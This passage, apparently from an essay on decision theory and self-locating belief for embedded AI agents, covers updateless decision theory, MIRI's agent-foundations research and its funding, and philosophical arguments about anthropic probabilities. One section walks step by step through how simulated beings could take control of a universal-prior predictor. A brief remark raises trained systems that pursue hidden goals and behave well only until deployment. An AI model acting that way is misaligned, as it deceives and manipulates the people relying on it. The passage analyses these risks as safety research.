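Dai replied with a different set of payoffs for the driver: 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for never leaving. The best policy is never to leave. Suppose the driver's policy is instead always to leave. Under SIA, the driver is then certain that this is the first exit. Continuing would lead to the second exit, where the driver would leave and get 0, so under CDT the driver should leave now and get 1. The theorem guarantees that the best policy passes this test, but bad policies can pass it too. EDT with SSA avoids this mistake because the driver assumes the same choice at both exits, and so compares 1 for leaving with 2 for continuing.

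EDT with SSA and the original UDT, now called UDT 1.0, both have trouble when copies see different things. UDT 1.0 chooses its response to one observation at a time. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe an agent that must press a red or a green button, then loses its memory and must press again, knowing that this is the second try. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects to press red on the other try, UDT 1.0 recommends red. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once and so picks green both times.

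Demski accepted Dai's correction, and a later note at the top of the essay reads, "I no longer endorse the particular direction this post advocates". Demski still stands by most of the essay's specific observations.

Researchers could divide the work in two ways. They could look for a good updateless viewpoint and a good account of the logical links between an agent and its copies, in which case the agent would never need anthropic probabilities. Or they could let the agent update on what it sees while doubting whether the scene is real. This second approach relies heavily on anthropic reasoning, and the problem of coordinating with copies remains. Demski favored it because he had found no satisfactory updateless viewpoint for agents that are uncertain about logic.

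A problem with two glass boxes illustrates this kind of doubt. You see $100 in the small box and $1,000 in the large one. Omega has simulated you in this situation, and it fills the large box for the real you only if the simulated you left the small box alone. If you trust your eyes, you take both boxes for $1,100. But suppose you think you are equally likely to be the simulation, and that you would still care about the real person's money if you were. Taking both is then worth $600 on average, because the real person gets $1,100 if you are real and $100 if you are the simulation. Taking just the large box is worth $1,000 either way.

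One objection is that a predictor may not need to simulate anything conscious, so you could infer from the fact that you are conscious that you are not the simulation. A defender of this approach has to reply that consciousness is irrelevant and that you might be located in any process whose result depends on your choice, which is a controversial view of the mind to adopt in order to support a decision theory.

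### How far new beliefs can rescue CDT

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether CDT can always reach the best plan if the agent has suitable beliefs about where it is. They begin with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a large opaque box if it expects you to leave a small box containing $1,000. You can model a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time as tossing a coin, simulating you on tails and filling the large box at random on heads. You then choose once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty, and SIA gives you a 1/3 chance of being the simulation. Leaving the $1,000 therefore gains $1,000,000 with probability 1/3 and loses $1,000 with probability 2/3, so CDT recommends leaving it.

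Cooper and colleagues proved that if the behavior of the predictors and twins varies smoothly with the agent's own chance of each act, there are beliefs under which the policy that is best in advance passes the CDT test. This does not hold in general if the predictors and twins can change their behavior suddenly. Cooper and colleagues constructed a problem whose only optimal policy fails the test under any beliefs that meet three modest conditions: the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, thinks that its act makes that copy more likely to do the same, and gives no probability to situations that cannot occur.

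Even where the rescue works, terrible policies can pass the test. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore has a 6/7 chance of being a simulation. Cooperating 88 percent of the time passes the test and is the best policy, with an expected payoff of about 2.19. Cooperating 36 percent of the time also passes, although it is the worst policy, with an expected payoff of about 1.68. Both pass because a tiny change in the probability of cooperating makes almost no difference to the expected payoff at either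 a maximum or a minimum.

Dorothea can calculate her 6/7 probability of being a simulation only if she already knows how Theodora's behavior depends on hers. The probability reflects that dependence, so she can't use it to discover the dependence.

### A prior that foresees everything

Planning in advance is hardest for embedded agents. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. Emmy is smaller than her world, so some possibilities will not occur to her until later, and she will have made no plan for them.

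An agent also learns by thinking. She may know a program's code for years before she works out its output. Demski and colleagues explain the problem with the obvious way to achieve logical updatelessness about such discoveries, which is to follow the policy that looked best before she had worked anything out. They use logical induction, a method that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, so a policy based on them would be almost arbitrary.

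One goal is for the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is to its advantage. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias and you watch some practice tosses. Omega then tosses the coin again, asking you for $10 on heads and paying you $100 on tails if it predicts you would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts what you would do after the practice tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If Omega averages what you would do over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay.

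It is not clear how to apply this to an agent's own thinking. Such an agent "observes" its whole state of belief, and a statement describing that state is too long for the agent to have given it a probability beforehand. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a version of logical induction that deals with the length problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would make UDT 1.0 workable, but have not proved it.

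Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, proposed that an agent should revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, then follow the policy that the revised prior recommends, without otherwise updating on what it has seen. They were concerned that early AI systems might rush to commit to policies before considering something that would have changed their choice.

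Demski took up the idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), using a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega tosses a coin once, gets heads, and keeps asking for another $100. Under ordinary UDT, the agent should keep paying forever, because the prior still gives tails half the weight. Demski asks whether the agent is at some point wasting its money on a world that isn't real. The LessWrong forum's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim only in general terms, as allowing some changes in probability without full updating.

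Demski had made a more concrete proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out how well it would do under each if it updated. It then chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the gains over that fallback. The choice depends on how the agent divides the prior. In the original counterfactual mugging, if a single hypothesis that the coin is fair covers both outcomes, paying gains $4,950. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under one and gains $10,000 under the other, so the product is negative and the agent refuses. In the green room, an agent whose fallback is to answer "heads" would keep that answer if it treated the two outcomes as separate hypotheses, and the world would end 999 times in a thousand.

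## Whether the designers of a safe AI need an answer

Nobody could run most of the agents these theories describe. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and UDT needs a prior that covers every possibility in advance. Before choosing an anthropic rule for a safe AI, a designer might ask whether such theory helps at all.

### Whether idealized theory makes systems safer

MIRI's case starts from the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. This solution would not have worked on a simulated board without those computers. A system smarter than its designers could find stranger solutions, so its good behavior in tests would be weak evidence about its behavior elsewhere. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want designers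 to know exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why that system should solve it. Researchers can't explain why a system works until it exists, but they can start defining the problem now.

MIRI researchers compare their work on embedded agency to the history of computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search the full tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why a practical shortcut works. Soares expects a formal account of agents inside their worlds to help explain practical AI methods in the same way. Without it, he argues, nobody could justify high confidence in a smarter-than-human system.

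Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who complains that a theorist's model is too slow to run. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that also happens in programs people do run. Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to science rather than engineering. They worry that developers will build powerful systems using the wrong basic concepts, not that an AI will cause a disaster because it is "bad at counterfactuals". Their case is hard to test because they predict no particular accident.

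Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, tried to assess the work in 2016. Its four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers examined papers MIRI had picked as noteworthy, and a program officer spent about 100 hours on the agenda. The funder concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap.

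In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one adviser expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where useful, so puzzles about systems that prove theorems about themselves would not arise. Another thought that developers would train systems to reason well and would have to find out by experiment how reliable those systems were.

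Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that a rule of thumb probably won't work if the method it approximates doesn't. He agreed with the advisers that developers would probably not understand how early smarter-than-human systems reason. Unlike them, he thought this would make the systems much harder to make safe, and that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

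Four of the papers were about logical uncertainty and one was about systems that reason about themselves. None was about anthropic reasoning, but Soares's comments make self-location part of the theory. He divides uncertainty about the physical world into uncertainty about what the laws of physics entail and uncertainty about where we are in the universe. On that view, every prediction about the physical world depends partly on self-location.

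A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) attributes the change largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a leading machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy remained skeptical on balance but now saw a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

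Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, sympathizes with MIRI's aims but thinks it has set "a very high bar". A complete theory of embedded agency would have to cover agents with limited computing power, so it would nearly specify the best possible program for a given machine. That would amount to a design for superintelligence, with only alignment left to solve. Wyeth adds that some problems of embedded agency, including some anthropic ones, have little to do with limited computing power. Researchers could study those problems with idealized agents and leave the rest for later.

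Wyeth also criticizes one of MIRI's examples. In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires a long calculation, and if the agent's processor gets too hot, the box destroys everything. Soares argues that AIXI's framework cannot represent this game, because AIXI's thinking has no physical effects. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI that controlled its own calculations would soon learn that some of them are followed by heat. If it did not control them, the game would be unfair, but it could still learn to predict the heat.

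In Wyeth's improved version, the heat damages the processor and makes the agent misbehave, as radiation does to the robot at the nuclear site. AIXI's failure to learn from such damage is a real gap, but it has no bearing on which copy the agent is.

MIRI has since stopped supporting this research team. In June 2024 it announced that its agent-foundations researchers, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had come to doubt that the work would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. In August, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

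A reader of MIRI's newsletter on the LessWrong forum asked why an organization that wants to pause AI would not fund the research that a pause would make time for. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to support it, though the employee was glad the work existed. Another employee, commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time".

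According to its *Research* page, MIRI now focuses on halting the development of increasingly general AI, mainly by talking to policymakers. Its plans for 2026 were for communications and governance (MIRI, 2025), and in November 2026 the newest posts on its blog were mostly about policy and public debate.

The 2016 reviewers and MIRI's leaders in 2024 both doubted that the theory would help with AI advancing rapidly through deep learning. The reviewers questioned whether it applied to deep learning systems, while MIRI's leaders thought it would come too late.

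### Whether self-location could make an AI's predictions unsafe

One argument links self-location to the danger that a search could turn up an agent with aims of its own. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this may happen when the search covers a large enough space of possibilities, and they count induction as a kind of search. Solomonoff induction searches every program, including some that compute whole universes with inhabitants. In *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016), Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four advisers, argued that these inhabitants could take control of the predictions.

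Suppose a company bases its decisions on a Solomonoff inductor that predicts a camera's data. The correct hypothesis is a program that computes our universe and reads off the data at the camera's location. The argument for a rival hypothesis is as follows.

1. Some short programs compute other universes with simple laws. The prior does not penalize long running times, so these programs can run until intelligent life appears.
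2. Some of that life realizes that people in other universes may use a universal prior to make important decisions, and wants to influence them.
3. These beings pick a place in their own universe that takes few bits to describe, and write a stream of data there. A program that computes their universe and reads off the data at that place is now one of the inductor's hypotheses.
4. They simulate worlds like ours and write down what the company's camera would record. Their program therefore makes the same predictions as the correct one, and no observation rules it out.
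5. When the company faces a decision that matters to them, they write whatever will lead it to act as they wish.

This would be harmless if the manipulators' program had a tiny weight, but it might outweigh the correct program. Suppose the laws of each universe take 400 bits to describe. Finding one camera among everything in our universe takes another 200 bits, so the correct program is 600 bits long. The manipulators can choose a place that takes only 50 bits to describe. They cannot write for every predictor at once, so suppose they divide their effort among 2¹⁰⁰ predictors whose decisions interest them, which adds the equivalent of another 100 bits. Their total is 550 bits, so their hypothesis gets 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the correct one. The inductor then assigns odds of about a quadrillion to one in favor of its data coming from the manipulators.

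These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why the danger depends on self-location. Both programs fit the data equally well and have equally simple laws, so the result depends only on how many bits each program uses to specify where the data come from.

A long record of correct predictions would not help. Demski and Garrabrant consider someone who wants a program that only ever prints 1. This person can watch the program's output but cannot read its code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such wait among programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length, so no practical amount of watching can prove that a program is safe.

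Researchers have proposed several remedies, including giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, since computing a universe full of schemers is slow. But computing our own universe is slow too, so the correct hypothesis also loses weight. Demski and Garrabrant add that limits on running time don't solve the general problem, because a slightly longer program can wait much longer before it misbehaves.

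Vanessa Kosoy's theory replaces bridge hypotheses with a search of the world for the agent's own program. This would remove the need to describe the camera's position, which is why the correct program falls behind in the example.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda describe a more cautious learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It imitates a human and keeps every hypothesis about the human that has enough weight. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns, and uses the remaining probability to ask the human what to do. If one hypothesis gives 90 percent to braking and 10 percent to accelerating, and another gives 20 and 80, the learner brakes with probability 20 percent, accelerates with probability 10 percent, and asks the other 70 percent of the time. A treacherous hypothesis can make the learner ask a question, but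 it cannot make any action more likely than the correct hypothesis does, as long as the learner still keeps the correct one. If the odds against the truth were a quadrillion to one, the learner would have to keep extremely improbable hypotheses, and it might have to ask a great many questions to decide between them.

There are good reasons to doubt that the argument applies to trained neural networks. A network does a limited amount of arithmetic for each prediction, far too little to compute a universe. Training adjusts the network's weights a little at a time and does not compare every program by its length, so the calculation of 550 bits against 600 has no obvious counterpart. The argument has a difficulty even for the ideal predictor, because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. No program can exactly simulate a world that contains a true Solomonoff inductor, so the manipulators would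 have to guess what it would do.

A capable network might still reason abstractly about who could be simulating it, as people do, without computing anyone's universe. Whether this changed its predictions would depend on its training. Demski and Garrabrant also warn, more generally, that training might produce a system that pursues its own goals and behaves well only until it is deployed. This warning applies more directly to such networks and does not depend on beings in other universes. The argument about the universal prior is a reason not to treat Solomonoff induction as a safe ideal to copy, but it is only weak evidence about the systems that companies now train.

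### Whether there is a correct answer to get wrong

An AI cannot be wrong about its position if there is no fact about what it ought to believe. In *Against Self-Location* (2024), the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam argues that for one kind of self-locating uncertainty, no assignment of probabilities is rationally compelling.

Adlam separates pure self-locating uncertainty from uncertainty that is only superficially about location. Suppose experimenters toss a coin to decide whether to wake you on Monday or Tuesday, and wake you only once. When you wake, your uncertainty about the day is only superficially about location, because the two answers belong to different courses of events, and the chances of the coin toss give the probability of each. If you are instead in the Incubator and know that the coin landed heads, your uncertainty is pure, because you know everything about the world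 except which of the two men you are.

The choice of a pure probability can change what you believe about ordinary facts. Suppose that in the dark you give tails a probability of 1/2 and, conditional on heads, give probability q to being the black-bearded man. When the lights come on and you see that you have a black beard, the probability of tails becomes 1/(1 + q). With an even split, q is 1/2 and the probability of tails is 2/3, as under SSA. But if nothing requires an even split, q could be anything from 0 to 1, and the probability of tails could be anything from 1/2 to 1.

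Adlam makes a practical argument and a theoretical one. The practical argument is that pure self-locating probabilities merely express a person's goals, so practical rationality cannot determine them. Stuart Armstrong's version of the Sleeping Beauty problem shows how this could work. The price Beauty should pay for a coupon depends on whether she cares about her total winnings or her average winnings per waking.

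The theoretical argument draws on Bertrand's paradox. Suppose you draw a line at random across a circle. The probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle is 1/3 if you choose two random points on the edge, 1/2 if you choose a random distance from the center, and 1/4 if you choose a random midpoint. You can't get an answer by treating all the possibilities alike until you say which possibilities you mean. For a real line, you could look at how somebody drew it, but you can't do the same in the Incubator because no process picked one of the two men to be you.

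Adam Elga, who defends the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty that SIA also gives, argued for the even split in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). While a man called Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him exactly and toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads. Both men wake in identical rooms. Elga first considers a variant in which only Al wakes on heads and only the duplicate wakes on tails. Whoever wakes should assign a 10 percent probability to heads, and therefore to being Al.

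Elga then returns to the case where both wake. Suppose one of them learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that he now has the same relevant evidence as the man in the variant, so he should also be 10 percent sure that he is Al. Let a be the probability he gave to being Al before he learned this. The coin has no bearing on who he is, so

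0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1.

The only solution is a = 1/2. Any other starting probability would conflict with the known bias of the coin.

Adlam criticizes arguments that carry probabilities over from ordinary cases to pure ones, and Elga's argument depends on doing this. In the variant, a coin decides which man wakes, so the uncertainty is superficial. In the original case, both men wake whatever happens, and someone who doubts that pure probabilities have correct values can deny that the evidence is the same in the two cases. But they then have to explain why it should matter that another man is awake in a different room, when the man who is reasoning knows that the same two possibilities remain.

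Designers may be able to work out what probability an AI should report from their goal alone, even if rationality does not settle the question. Suppose a company runs 1,000 identical robots, one in a real factory and 999 in simulations that look the same from inside. It penalizes each robot by the square of the error in its reported probability of being the real one. If the company wants the lowest total penalty, every robot should report 1/1,000. If only the real robot's accuracy matters, every robot should report that it is certainly real, although 999 of them will be wrong.

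Designers can also recognize some bad designs without settling that question. A robot that combined a halfer's beliefs with CDT, for example, would accept Hitchcock's losing series of bets.
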